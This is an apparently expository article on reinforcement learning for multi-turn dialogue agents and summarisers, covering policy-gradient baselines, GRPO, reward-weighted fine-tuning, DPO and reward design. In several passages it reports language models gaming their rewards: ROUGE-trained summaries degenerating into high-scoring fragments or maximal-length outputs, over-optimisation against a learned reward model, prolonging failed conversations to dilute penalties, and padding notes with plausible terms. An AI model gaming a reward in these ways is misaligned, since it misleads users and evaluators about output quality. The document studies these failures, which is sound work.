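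$$\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_j\log p(u_j\mid\text{earlier turns})+\sum_{j,t}\log\pi_\theta(x_{j,t}\mid h_{j,t}).$$

Here $h_{j,t}$ is all the text before token $x_{j,t}$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, which this literature calls the policy. The user reacts to the model's words, but those words are already part of the earlier turns, so the user's terms don't contain $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient.

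The user still affects training through the reward and the context for the model's next turn. If a rude reply makes the user leave, the reward falls, and the rude reply becomes less likely. *MIMESIS* (2026), a method for training agents against simulated users, leaves the user's words out of the loss, as next-token training does. It also keeps the simulator fixed while the agent trains. If the simulator and agent shared parameters, the gradient terms for the user's words would no longer be zero.

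One can also subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the short proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled text. The subtracted term is $b\sum_\tau\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$. Probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The full policy gradient is then

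$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R(\tau)-b)\sum_{j,t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x_{j,t}\mid h_{j,t})\right].$$

The difference $R-b$ is the advantage. A step that reduces NLL on a recorded conversation follows the same inner sum with a weight of 1. The policy gradient uses a conversation the model wrote itself and replaces the weight of 1 with the advantage, which can be negative. A developer can therefore reuse the code for NLL and multiply each conversation's loss by its advantage.

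### One update from four conversations

Suppose a customer writes that their parcel is late. The model opens with "Sure" or "Hello", then either asks for the order number or guesses at the cause, choosing each option with probability one half. Only asking for the order number solves the problem, and the opening makes no difference. Four sampled conversations score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting their average of 0.5 as the baseline gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5.

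The update changes the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For an option with probability $p$, the push on its raw score is $(R-b)(1-p)$ if the model chose it and $-(R-b)p$ if it didn't.

| Conversation | Opening | Next move | Reward | Advantage | Push on "Sure" | Push on asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure | asks | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Sure | guesses | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
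| 3 | Hello | guesses | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 4 | Sure | asks | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.25 |

The update makes asking more likely, as it should. It also makes "Sure" more likely, though half as strongly, only because both successful conversations happened to open with it. This happens because every token in a conversation gets the same advantage, whether or not it mattered. In the next batch, the successful conversations might happen to open with "Hello" instead. Over many batches, the effects on the opening word cancel out, while asking keeps becoming more likely. The variation between batches is the variance of the gradient estimate, and when it is high, the developer needs many conversations to average out these coincidences.

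The baseline reduces this noise. Without it, the weights would be 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the pushes on "Sure" and on asking would both average +0.25. Leaving it out would be far worse if success scored 10 and failure 9, because the push on "Sure" would be 2.5 while the push on asking would still be 0.25.

A baseline doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which turns or tokens earned the reward. Suppose the model in the first conversation asked for the order number, got it, and then asked again. Both questions get +0.5. Training makes the second question less likely only if conversations without it score higher on average, and a reward for solving the problem may not reflect the user's annoyance at being asked twice.

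The problem gets worse as conversations get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a set-up in which software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If one wrong action at turn 3 makes such a task fail, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty. Most support chats are much shorter, but even a ten-turn chat contains many inconsequential choices, like "Sure", for each one that decides the outcome.

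### Three ways to choose the baseline

A critic is a network that learns to predict the reward from the conversation so far. Its prediction can serve as a separate baseline for every turn, so a success with a difficult customer counts for more than one with an easy customer. However, the developer has to train this second network alongside the first, and the critic's errors affect the update.

Rennie and colleagues avoided the critic by using the model's own greedy output, in which it always takes the most probable token. They called this self-critical training. If $\hat\tau$ is the greedy output, the loss is

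$$L_{\mathrm{SC}}=-(R(\tau)-R(\hat\tau))\sum_{j,t}\log\pi_\theta(x_{j,t}\mid h_{j,t}),$$

with the reward difference held fixed during differentiation. A sample becomes more likely only if it beats what the model would normally produce. Rennie and colleagues used it to train image captioners on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions. The score was 90.9 after ordinary training, 104.9 with Ranzato and colleagues' earlier method, which learned its baseline, and 106.3 with self-critical training. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, later applied the same loss to summaries.

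The greedy baseline is less attractive for conversations because it requires an extra full conversation with the user, and because a single outcome is a crude baseline when rewards are 0 or 1. If the greedy conversation succeeds, the four advantages in the example become 0, −1, −1 and 0, so the model learns only from failures. If it fails, they become 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the model learns only from successes.

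The average reward of the other samples is a less noisy baseline. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) drew five captions per image and gave each the mean reward of the other four as its baseline. This lowered the variance of the gradient and raised CIDEr from 126.6 to 129.6 on a transformer. On a different captioner, the gain averaged only 0.6 over five runs. The number of samples matters, because with only one other sample as the baseline, CIDEr was slightly lower than with the greedy output.

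In the parcel example, leaving each conversation's own reward out of the average gives advantages of ±2/3 instead of ±0.5. Averaging over the whole group always scales the advantages by a constant factor, here 3/4, so it changes only the size of the step.

### Multi-turn GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, builds on the group average. It samples $G$ conversations from the same starting point and also divides by the standard deviation of their rewards:

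$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The parcel conversations then get advantages of ±1. If only one of the four had succeeded, it would get +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so rare successes count heavily. The division also removes the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same ±1 as two successes and two failures, even if the 0.01 difference is only noise from an unreliable judge.

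Conversations are slow to generate, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated model, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_{i,j,t}$ of each token's current probability to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. Leaving aside adjustments for length and penalties for moving away from a reference model, the loss is

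$$L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j,t}\min\left(\rho_{i,j,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,j,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\right).$$

At the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the policy gradient from above. With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the direction set by its advantage, clipping stops that token's term from contributing to the gradient.

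The multi-turn version gives $A_i$ to every token of every reply in conversation $i$. Implementations treat length differently. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents to play Minecraft, divides by the number of turns and by the length of each response. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, does not divide by trajectory length because doing so would weaken the signal from hard tasks that take more steps.

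The derivation contains a plain sum over tokens, which supports leaving out the division by length. Dividing by the number of turns would give each turn of a failed 20-turn conversation a tenth of the penalty given to each turn of a failed 2-turn conversation. A model that was going to fail anyway could then reduce its penalty per turn by prolonging the conversation.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This is common when the model succeeds nearly always or almost never. OpenWebRL discards such groups.

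### Finding the turn that mattered

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, compared these methods on a task where the useful questions can be counted exactly. A customer in a shop refers to an item, such as "that jacket", and the model sees a list of items the customer could mean. The model can name one, which scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or ask about an attribute such as brand or price, which subtracts 0.1. It may ask at most three questions, and a scripted user answers them truthfully.

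They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate an oracle that knew the right item and always asked the question that best narrowed the list. Starting from this model, they tried GRPO with four conversations per group and ArCHer, an earlier method whose critic estimates the value of each utterance. They also built BACE, which freezes the language model and trains only a critic that chooses between asking and answering.

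The last three columns show how often each method asked the same number of questions as the oracle, grouped by how many the oracle needed.

| Method | Average reward | One needed | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.938 | 97.8% | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 99.2% | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 98.5% | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 97.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

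GRPO and ArCHer both made the model worse at conversations that needed several questions. The GRPO result is an average of five runs that varied widely, because one stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. The last column is based on only 48 test conversations.

The comparison puts reinforcement learning at a disadvantage because the imitated oracle is close to optimal by design, which left little to improve. GRPO also had little to learn from, as a pass over 11,035 episodes produced only 38 to 66 parameter updates, probably because most groups had four identical rewards. Still, the damage occurred where one would expect it from a shared advantage, which reinforces or discourages a useful question and a redundant one together when both are in the same conversation.

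ArCHer gives each utterance its own value and took thousands of steps, but it did no better than GRPO, so a critic helps only if its estimates are good. To give BACE's critic a better start, Khebour and Krishnaswamy copied the state of the conversation at each point in 150 training episodes and played out both asking and answering. They then trained the critic on the difference in results, which directly measures the credit for the decision.

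However, BACE also had the advantage of a program that worked out which items were still possible and passed the list to the critic. Few conversations offer such a list, and the other methods had to infer it from the dialogue. More than 99% of BACE's decisions matched the rule of asking while more than one item remained, which a programmer could write in one line.

If each turn has its own reward, the advantage can vary within a conversation. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) varies it by turn but keeps the average over turns equal to the conversation's GRPO advantage. Suppose a conversation's two turns score 1 and 0, and the group's average is 0.5. Ordinary GRPO gives both turns an advantage of zero, while the turn-level version makes the first turn more likely and the second less likely.

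A turn's own reward can miss what the turn made possible later, such as the better answer that follows a clarifying question. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MT-GRPO, which gives early turns both their own reward and a share of the final outcome. *UserRL* (2025) uses a simpler method that combines the turn rewards into one score for the whole conversation, either by adding them up or by favouring early progress. This changes which conversations score higher, but every token in a conversation again gets the same advantage.

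*VETTA* (2026) goes back to using a critic, which it trains to make two estimates, one for whole replies and one for the tokens within them. Other methods estimate a reply's effect by simulating how the conversation might continue. Zhang counts 56 credit-assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 but does not rank them, because their experiments differ too much to compare.

### Weighting the likelihood by the reward

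Every method so far needs fresh conversations from the current model, which makes training slow. A cheaper route is to generate conversations once, score them, and then train with NLL, giving better conversations more weight. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, call their version Refit. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{j,t}\log\pi_\theta(x_{j,t}\mid h_{j,t})\right],$$

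where $\pi_0$ is the model that generated the conversations. The user's turns drop out as before.

To justify this, Mukherjee and colleagues write the average reward of the new model as an average over the old conversations, each weighted by $r=\pi_\theta(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)$. Because $r\ge 1+\log r$, replacing $r$ with $1+\log r$ gives a lower bound as long as no reward is negative. This bound equals the Refit objective up to a constant. The bound is exact when the two models are equal and gets looser as they become more different.

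This looseness can change which model is optimal. Suppose there are two possible replies, equally likely under $\pi_0$, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. To maximize the average reward, the model should always choose the first. But the Refit objective is highest when each reply's probability is proportional to its old probability times its reward, so the model would choose the first reply only 53% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, this problem disappears and Refit becomes ordinary NLL on the successful conversations.

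A variant called Swift subtracts the average reward for the task and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Conversations that score below average then get negative weights, so the model also learns from failures, but the lower bound no longer holds. The objective also has no maximum, because it keeps rising as the log-probability of a negatively weighted conversation falls, and that log-probability can fall without limit. GRPO limits this effect with clipping, while Swift relies on stopping training in time.

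Mukherjee and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three-turn conversations about questions from six datasets. GPT-4o's overall rating of each conversation was the training reward. In most experiments, the user was a script that posed the question, told the model to think harder and asked for a final answer. Swift had the most accurate final answers in 7 of 12 comparisons. On science questions from the ARC dataset, it reached 79.9% when the model reasoned before replying, compared with 69.9% for plain fine-tuning on the best conversations. Without the reasoning, plain fine-tuning reached 79.7% and Swift 77.8%.

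Mukherjee and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the model could ask clarifying questions. Accuracy rose from 10% to 24% with Swift and 28% with Refit on one dataset, and from 6% to 26% with Swift and 24% with Refit on the other. But the untrained model got the highest overall rating from the judge in both experiments. On the second dataset, its rating was 5.47, compared with 4.63 for Swift and 5.03 for Refit. Training had apparently lowered the score it was meant to raise. They call the ratings comparable to the best baselines, which overstates the results on the second dataset.

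Training on logs can also go wrong if the people who wrote them knew things that the text doesn't show. Zhang proves that it may then be impossible to recover even the sign of an action's effect. Suppose telephone agents apologize exactly when a customer sounds angry, and every call ends well. The transcripts fit two explanations equally well. Apologizing might always work, while not apologizing would have failed with the angry customers. Or not apologizing might always work, while an apology would have annoyed the calm ones. Conversations sampled from the model itself avoid this problem, because the model saw only the text.

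### Exponential weights

Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, start from a different goal, which is to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a frozen reference model. If one could choose any distribution over conversations, the best would be the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by $e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$ and rescaled. DRIFT trains towards it with weighted NLL:

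$$L_{\mathrm{DRIFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}\log p_\theta(\tau)\right],$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the conversations sampled for the same problem. Smaller values of $\beta$ favour the best conversations more strongly. At $\beta=0.1$, the value that Mu and colleagues used, the replies with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 would end up with probabilities of 73% and 27%. The four parcel conversations would get weights of almost exactly 2, 0, 0 and 2.

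DRIFT is designed for problems with checkable answers. The model proposes an answer and, if the answer is wrong, gets a fixed message and tries again, for at most five attempts. The conversation ends at the first correct answer, so every earlier turn in a successful conversation is a mistake. Weighting all the turns equally would teach the model those mistakes. DRIFT therefore departs from its own formula and trains only on the last turn, with the earlier ones as context. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this gave higher accuracy than training on every turn.

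On three mathematics benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved an average of 49.5% of problems within five tries after training with DRIFT, compared with 48.5% after UFO, an online reinforcement learning method, and 46.7% after plain fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 41.2%, 39.9% and 36.2%. DRIFT matched online training while using close to the same amount of compute as fine-tuning. Multiple-choice tests are a weaker measure of reasoning, because a model that never repeats a wrong answer is certain to solve a four-option question within five tries.

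The shortcut would not carry over to most dialogue. The last turn of a support chat is often a goodbye, and the turn that solved the problem came earlier. Exponential weights also favour gambles when the user's behaviour is uncertain. Suppose one reply always leads to a reward of 0.6, and another leads to 1 or 0 with equal chance. The first has the higher average reward, but at $\beta=0.1$ the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is about 403 for the first and 11,014 for the second, so training would push the model to gamble 96% of the time. DRIFT avoids this problem because its feedback is fixed. Mu and colleagues leave open-ended dialogue and unpredictable human feedback to future work.

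Refit, Swift and DRIFT are also limited to reweighting what the original model generated. If it never asked about the budget, reweighting won't teach it to. Mu and colleagues found a modest gain from generating a second batch of conversations partway through training.

### Learning from pairs of conversations

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, needs only to know which of two conversations is better. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, write the version for whole trajectories as

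$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right),$$

where $\tau^+$ is the better conversation, $\tau^-$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The user's probabilities appear both above and below the fraction bars, so they cancel.

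The first two parcel conversations can serve as a pair. Before training, the model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2. The first step raises the log-probability of the successful conversation with weight $\beta/2$ and lowers that of the failed one with the same weight. These are the earlier advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, multiplied by $\beta$. As the model learns to separate the two conversations, the weights shrink towards zero, so DPO needs no clipping.

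DPO doesn't account for how far apart two rewards are, so a pair with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 counts as much as one with 1 and 0. It also constrains only the gap between the two conversations' log-probabilities. The loss can fall while both conversations become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the lower-scoring one falls further. The probability they lose may go to text that nobody has scored.

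Credit assignment is no better than in GRPO, since every turn of the preferred conversation is reinforced equally. Truong and colleagues object to this and instead pair similar steps from the two trajectories, applying the DPO loss to each pair. They work with agents that plan and call tools, whose steps are fairly easy to match. They still use the final outcome to label the better step in each pair, so a good question in a conversation that later failed would count as the worse step.

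## Training summarisers on a score for the whole summary

Summarisation is a simpler test of these methods than conversation. The model reads a text and writes a single output, which developers can often compare with a human-written summary. No user replies, so they don't need a user simulator. The policy gradient works as before, with the summary in place of the conversation. If summaries get worse while the reward rises, the cause must be the reward or how strongly developers optimised for it, because there is no simulator to introduce errors.

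### What ROUGE counts

The usual automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Cao (2021), in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*, gives the standard definitions. ROUGE-1 counts matching words and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. Let $m$ be the number of matches, $g$ the number of words (or pairs) in the generated summary, and $r$ the number in the reference. Precision is $m/g$ and recall is $m/r$. The F1 score combines them:

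$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2m}{g+r}.$$

For ROUGE-L, $m$ is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Papers usually multiply all these scores by 100.

If the reference is "The parcel left on Monday", the false summary "The parcel left on Tuesday" scores 80 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L because four of its five words match. The true summary "It shipped Monday" scores only 25.

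Adding a word to the summary always raises $g$ by one, but it raises $m$ by one only if the word matches. The expected score therefore goes up whenever the chance of a match is greater than $m/(g+r)$, which is half the current F1. At a ROUGE-1 score of 40, adding any word with more than a 20% chance of matching raises the expected score, even if the word isn't part of a sentence.

### Three versions of one summariser

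In 2017, Paulus and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on such a score. They used a recurrent network, small by current standards, and 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with their published summaries. They first trained the network with NLL. Starting from the best version, they continued training in two ways. One used only a ROUGE-L reward, with the self-critical loss. The other used a mixture,

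$$L=\gamma L_{\mathrm{SC}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\mathrm{NLL}},$$

with $\gamma=0.9984$, a weight that also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses.

For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which system had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
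| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only version had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest human ratings. Its most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, who couldn't start the Bahrain Grand Prix, its summary opens with two good sentences, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends with the word "And". This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the NLL version and 44.00 for the mixture. The reference summary says that Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg all season, so the fragments match some of its words but have no clear meaning.

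According to the fragments, Button also out-qualified someone. The other two summaries are more readable but no more reliable. According to the mixture's summary, Button was somebody's team-mate for 11 races in Bahrain, which is also false. The raters did not score accuracy separately.

When Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. This may be because ROUGE-2 scores were only about 15. Under the rule for adding words, another word was therefore worth adding if the pair it completed had more than about a 7.5% chance of appearing in the reference.

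The mixture kept 39% of the gain in ROUGE-L without the damage to readability. Its ratings were about 0.3 higher than the NLL version's, but Paulus and colleagues report no significance test. On New York Times articles, which have shorter summaries, the mixture kept nearly all of the gain, scoring 43.10 in ROUGE-L, compared with 43.27 for the reward alone and 40.41 for NLL. Nobody rated those summaries, so it is unclear whether the reward did less harm there.

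### Better rewards than ROUGE

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, reanalysed the human ratings from that experiment and found that ROUGE-L hardly predicted them, with rank correlations of 0.13 for readability and 0.18 for relevance. Readability and relevance ratings correlated at 0.77 with each other, so the reward-only summaries may have scored low on relevance partly because they were hard to read.

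Their alternative tests whether questions about the article can be answered from the summary. A program blanks out a name in a sentence from the article, and a question-answering model reads the summary and tries to fill the blank. One score measures how closely the model's answer matches the missing name, and another is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Neither needs a reference summary. The probability score correlated at 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance. These correlations are still weak but clearly better than ROUGE's. The score may capture some readability because the question-answering model learned from ordinary prose and has trouble with garbled text.

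Scialom and colleagues combined ROUGE-L with the two question-answering scores, once with equal weights and once with weights chosen to predict the earlier human ratings. They then trained a news summariser on each reward, and three English speakers rated the resulting summaries of 50 new articles.

| Reward added to NLL | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
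| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combination, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Combination, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human-written summaries | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

With fitted weights, relevance rose by 0.39 and readability barely changed. Equal weights raised ROUGE-L's share of the reward from 23% to 33%, and readability was a point lower.

The ROUGE-L row is more worrying than the 2017 result because readability fell sharply to 2.14, even though Scialom and colleagues describe all their reward-trained models as using the mixed loss. Adding a likelihood term therefore doesn't guarantee readable text. Their experiment also doesn't support their conclusion that, with their better reward, they no longer needed NLL to keep summaries readable. The combined rewards used $\gamma=0.5$, which gives NLL a far larger share of the loss than in Paulus and colleagues' mixture.

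Scialom and colleagues could also train on the test articles, because the question-answering scores need no reference summary. This raised relevance to 6.80, with readability at 6.89. A developer would have to retrain the model on each new batch of documents to get the same benefit.

Celikyilmaz, Bosselut and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization*, kept ROUGE but divided the credit among sentences. Each sentence earns the increase in ROUGE that it brings:

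$$r(o_q)=\mathrm{ROUGE}(o_1,\dots,o_q)-\mathrm{ROUGE}(o_1,\dots,o_{q-1}),$$

where $o_q$ is the $q$-th sentence. If the score is 30 after one sentence, 42 after two and 40 after three, the sentences earn 30, 12 and −2. The rewards add up to the score of the whole summary, and a sentence that only repeats earlier content loses points because it adds length without new matches.

They also added an auxiliary loss that penalises similarity between the network's internal states at the ends of neighbouring sentences. In their simplest network, the loss raised ROUGE-1 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles from 36.12 to 36.90 but lowered ROUGE-L from 33.83 to 33.00. Their best network had three encoders that each read part of the article and exchanged information. Adding the reward to its training raised ROUGE-L from 36.03 to 37.92.

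They did not compare sentence rewards with a single final reward on the same network, so the benefit of rewarding each sentence is unknown. The human evaluation doesn't show it either, because it compared a one-encoder network with the three-encoder network, both trained on ROUGE rewards.

### Learning the reward from human comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to predict which summaries people prefer and used its output as the reward. They showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. Their public dataset contains 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model gives a summary $y$ of a post $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and its training loss for one comparison is

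$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred summary and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the preferred summary scores one point higher, the model treats the preference as 73% likely.

They then trained the summariser with PPO, a policy gradient method that combines a critic with the kind of clipping used in GRPO. The whole summary received the reward

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

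The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the summariser after ordinary training on human-written summaries. The average of the logarithm over summaries from the model being trained is the KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This penalty replaces the NLL term in the earlier mixtures. It keeps the model's output varied and similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with NLL. A reward-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, but its summaries were longer, and length explained about a third of its lead over an NLL-trained model of the same size. After adjustment for length, people still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Ratings for coverage,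 accuracy and coherence all rose, with coverage improving most. There was no sign that this level of optimisation reduced fluency.

Optimising too strongly against the reward model made the summaries worse, a problem called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of the reward model to train a series of summarisers with different values of $\beta$, then asked people to compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with human preferences.

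One of these summarisers had moved 250 nats away from the reference model. Summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so this is more than 5 nats per token. The reference model gave each chosen token, on geometric average, less than 1/180 of the probability that the summariser gave it.

Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, either from ROUGE or from a reward model. As they chose from more summaries, human preference peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward model, and at a much lower level. They did not train the summariser in this experiment, so the weakness was in ROUGE itself and not in the policy gradient.

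The older measures also became less useful as summaries improved. ROUGE matched people's choices about 57% of the time when both summaries came from NLL-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, when both came from the reward-trained model. On those reward-trained pairs, the probability that an NLL-trained model gave to each summary predicted people's choices no better than ROUGE did, while the reward model still matched them 62% of the time. A drop in likelihood is therefore poor evidence that a summary has got worse, at least once summaries are reasonably good.

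The reward model was itself biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

### Checking the facts in summaries of dialogues

Several recent systems learn to summarise dialogues from a reward based on the summary's content. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. Computing the reward takes four steps.

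1. Before training, GPT-4o lists the individual facts in each conversation.
2. The model writes three notes for the conversation, and GPT-4o splits each note into separate claims.
3. Precision is the share of a note's claims that the conversation supports. Recall is the share of the conversation's facts that the note contains.
4. The reward for GRPO is the F1 of the two, multiplied by 10.

On held-out conversations, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692. On a second dataset, precision rose less (0.886 to 0.908) and recall rose about as much (0.652 to 0.697). The trained model still left out about three facts in ten.

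The model was trained on these same measures, so the independent check matters more. GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training on the second dataset. It more often preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity, and it counted fewer omissions and unsupported statements in them. It found little difference in organisation. The paper's abstract also reports a preference for factuality, but its detailed results describe the two models as nearly equal in this respect. The experiment found no increase in length or loss of organisation, although no clinician read the notes. The starting model had not been fine-tuned on clinical notes, so ordinary NLL training might have achieved some of the same gains.

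Olev and Alumäe (2026) compared reward training with NLL in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*. Their models write notes directly from audio recordings of synthetic consultations. After fine-tuning with NLL, they trained the models on the same examples with a method related to GRPO. The reward was concept F1, which compares the medical terms in the note with those in a reference note written by another AI system. For the smaller model, concept F1 rose from 0.496 to 0.547 on validation recordings.

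ROUGE-2 rose too, from 0.340 to 0.364. In the final competition, the smaller model narrowly beat a rival on concept F1 (0.543 to 0.540) but scored lower on ROUGE-2 (0.351 to 0.370). Olev and Alumäe call this an expected side effect of training on concepts instead of wording. But the reward training had improved ROUGE-2 in their own validation results, which is evidence against that explanation.

A model could exploit this reward by filling the note with plausible medical terms, but Olev and Alumäe argue that the precision half of F1 prevented this. Their notes averaged 295 to 297 words, about the same as those of the other leading teams, and the larger model's precision was higher than its recall (0.59 against 0.54). The penalty for guessing is fairly mild, though. By the rule for adding words, at an F1 of 0.54, adding a term still raises the expected score if the term has more than a 27%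 chance of appearing in the reference note.

A separate AI judge checked the notes against the transcripts and found that 0.08% of the larger model's claims were hallucinations, the lowest rate in the competition. This shows that a model trained on concept F1 can be accurate, but not whether the reward training changed its accuracy, because the judge did not score the same model before that stage. The training may have made the smaller model less concise, since it scored 4.16 out of 5 for conciseness and its closest rival scored 4.37.

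Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, varied the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same. On Chinese customer service dialogues, they first used GRPO with only BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's representations of their meaning. For a 3-billion-parameter model, BERTScore rose from 76.6 to 83.1, while ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, fell from 50.9 to 47.2. Adding ROUGE to the reward raised ROUGE-1 to 58.0 and left BERTScore almost unchanged at 83.2. Raising BERTScore therefore did not require losing word overlap, which fell because the first reward did not include it.

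On SAMSum, a set of short English messenger chats, they added a reward from a model that scored each summary for coverage, inference, faithfulness and conciseness. The table compares summaries from two versions of Qwen3, both of which reason before writing, with the human-written ones.

| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Faithfulness | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added reward | 50.78 | 0.685 | 0.488 |
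| With the added reward | 49.78 | 0.835 | 0.668 |
| Human-written | – | 0.755 | 0.497 |

Training lowered ROUGE-1 by only one point and improved faithfulness, the share of a summary's claims that an automatic detector finds support for in the chat. But the same detector finds no support for a quarter of the claims in the human-written summaries. Some of those claims may be wrong, but others are probably fair inferences that the detector missed. The trained model may therefore have gained partly by stating things in a way that is easier to check. The preference score also came from a model, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the new summaries.

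### Summaries that guide the rest of a conversation

A summary can also serve as an assistant's memory, in which case its errors affect the rest of the conversation. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to update a summary of the user's goals, preferences and mood after every turn. A separate assistant, which stayed fixed during training, saw only this summary and the most recent messages. The users were simulated, so their true goals and preferences were known.

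A model rewarded only for the accuracy of its final summary scored 8.79 out of 10 on that measure, but GPT-4.1 rated user satisfaction 0.30 points lower than when the assistant had no summary. Jeong and colleagues attribute the lower rating to errors in earlier summaries, which the reward does not penalise and which mislead the assistant during the conversation.

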